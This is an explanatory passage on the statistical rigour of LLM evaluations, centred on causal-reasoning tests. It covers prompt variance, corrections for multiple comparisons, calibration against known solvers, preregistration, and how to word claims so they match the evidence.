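The choice of prompt adds another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this error does not shrink as the number of questions grows. Suppose a model scores about 90%, and scores vary between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of three points. With one prompt and 1,000 independent questions, the score's standard error is about 3.1 points. Increasing the number of questions to 10,000 reduces it only to 3.0, while using nine prompts on the original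 1,000 questions reduces it to about 1.4.

A tester who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good AI models and compared every pair. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six comparisons was falsely significant. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. In real data on six LLMs, five of 15 differences were significant before the correction and three after it.

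Ten question types and five prompts would give 50 comparisons. At a 5% significance threshold, an average of 2.5 would be false positives if there were no real differences. The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the tester made, including unreported ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing LLMs, does this by running all the pairwise comparisons itself before correcting them.

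### Calibrating the test on known solvers

Before testing an AI model, an evaluator can run the test on two programs whose methods are known. One calculates the correct answer from the causal model. The other uses only associations and would answer 0.50 when asked about treating everyone in the original hospital.

If the causal program gets 7% of the items wrong, the answer key, wording or grading needs checking. If the associational program gets 30% of the conflict items right, many of them are not conflict items. A trained classifier, like the random forest that scored 87% on CLADDER, can reveal shortcuts that neither program uses.

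The causal program should work from the same evidence as the AI model, so that its error rate shows how many mistakes are unavoidable. For example, the program gets the sign wrong 26% of the time when it works from four of Xun's interventional records.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses another control, comparing two samples of answers from the same AI model. The model hasn't changed between samples, so if the test detects differences more often than the expected false alarm rate, that points to a fault in the test. For methods that examine a model's internals, a network with random weights can serve as a similar control.

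The evaluator should set the pass mark after these calibrations but before testing the AI model, because someone who has already seen a score of 71% can too easily settle on a pass mark of 70%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the objectives and methods before collecting data. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), also tells evaluators to use separate questions for improving prompts and for the final test. In a causal test, the two sets should come from different graphs, so that prompts are not tested on the same graph they were tuned on.

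### Passing and failing

An AI model can fail a causal test for reasons that have little to do with causation. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three kinds:

- The task demands an unrelated skill. LLMs often seem worse at grammar when asked which of two sentences is better than when researchers compare the probabilities the LLMs give to the sentences.
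- The AI model has too little computation. Some fail when they must answer immediately but succeed when they can write out intermediate steps.
- Another process interferes. A small network that had learned a general method for clock arithmetic still made errors on new sums until further training removed its memorised answers.

Whether a pass or a failure is more informative depends on the test. Suppose a test involves so much arithmetic that an AI model with the right causal model passes only 40% of the time, while one without it passes 5% of the time. A pass favours the hypothesis that the AI has the causal model by 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1, but a failure counts against it by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1.

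Suppose an easy test contains a shortcut that lets an AI model without the right causal model pass 90% of the time, while one with it passes 98% of the time. A pass then favours the causal model by only about 1.09 to 1, while a failure counts against it by 5 to 1.

Testers can learn more from failures by checking the component skills separately. In the hospital with 70% severe patients, for example, the correct recovery rate if everybody is treated is 0.55. An AI model that sets up the correct weighted average but miscalculates it has made an arithmetic error. An answer of 0.45 suggests a causal error, because that is the recovery rate among the patients the doctors would choose to treat under their original policy. More computation, a clearer prompt or a calculator should fix the arithmetic error but may not fix the causal one.

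Making a pass more informative is harder, because testers can't list every possible shortcut. Random questions partly help. If an AI model answers 300 independent random questions without an error, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%, but its error rate on systems that the tester could not have drawn is still unknown.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A test needs a definition of what it measures. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a review of 445 LLM benchmarks found that more than half had a contested definition or none at all. Slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

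"Causal reasoning" is too broad a definition of what a test measures, since it covers remembering that smoking causes cancer, calculating the effect of a treatment and working out Ravi's service fee. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) says that a valid test's results should correlate with results from tests of similar abilities, but not with results from other tests. If scores on a causal test closely track scores on an arithmetic test with no causal content, the causal test may mostly measure arithmetic.

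The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a precise definition limits what evaluators can claim from the results, but its guidance does not cover how to interpret those results. For the hospital, some suitable wordings would be:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Answers 94% of questions like these correctly" | A score with a margin of error that allows for clusters and prompts |
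| "Predicts these interventions" | Correct predictions for new hospitals, including conflict items, checked against known results |
| "Still predicts them when the patient mix changes from 20% to 80% severe" | Predictions across that range, made before seeing new records |
| "Infers hidden conditions in past cases" | Correct counterfactual answers for individual cases that differ from the average |
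| "Answers as if it used this causal model" | A causal model built from some of the answers that correctly predicts the rest |
| "Uses this mechanism" | Internal edits that change answers as predicted, including on new tasks, and a large loss of accuracy when the relevant activity is removed |

A later claim does not necessarily imply the earlier ones. For example, an AI model might use the right mechanism internally but still make too many arithmetic errors to predict interventions reliably. A better score on the earlier tests also cannot replace the evidence for the last claim. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that the accuracy of answers gives limited support for conclusions about the process that produced them.

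Reports of failure need equally careful wording. One test rarely justifies the claim that a model cannot reason about causes. Another tester can more easily check a specific claim, such as that the model failed with all nine prompts to predict the effect of treating everybody, but did the same arithmetic correctly when given the formula.
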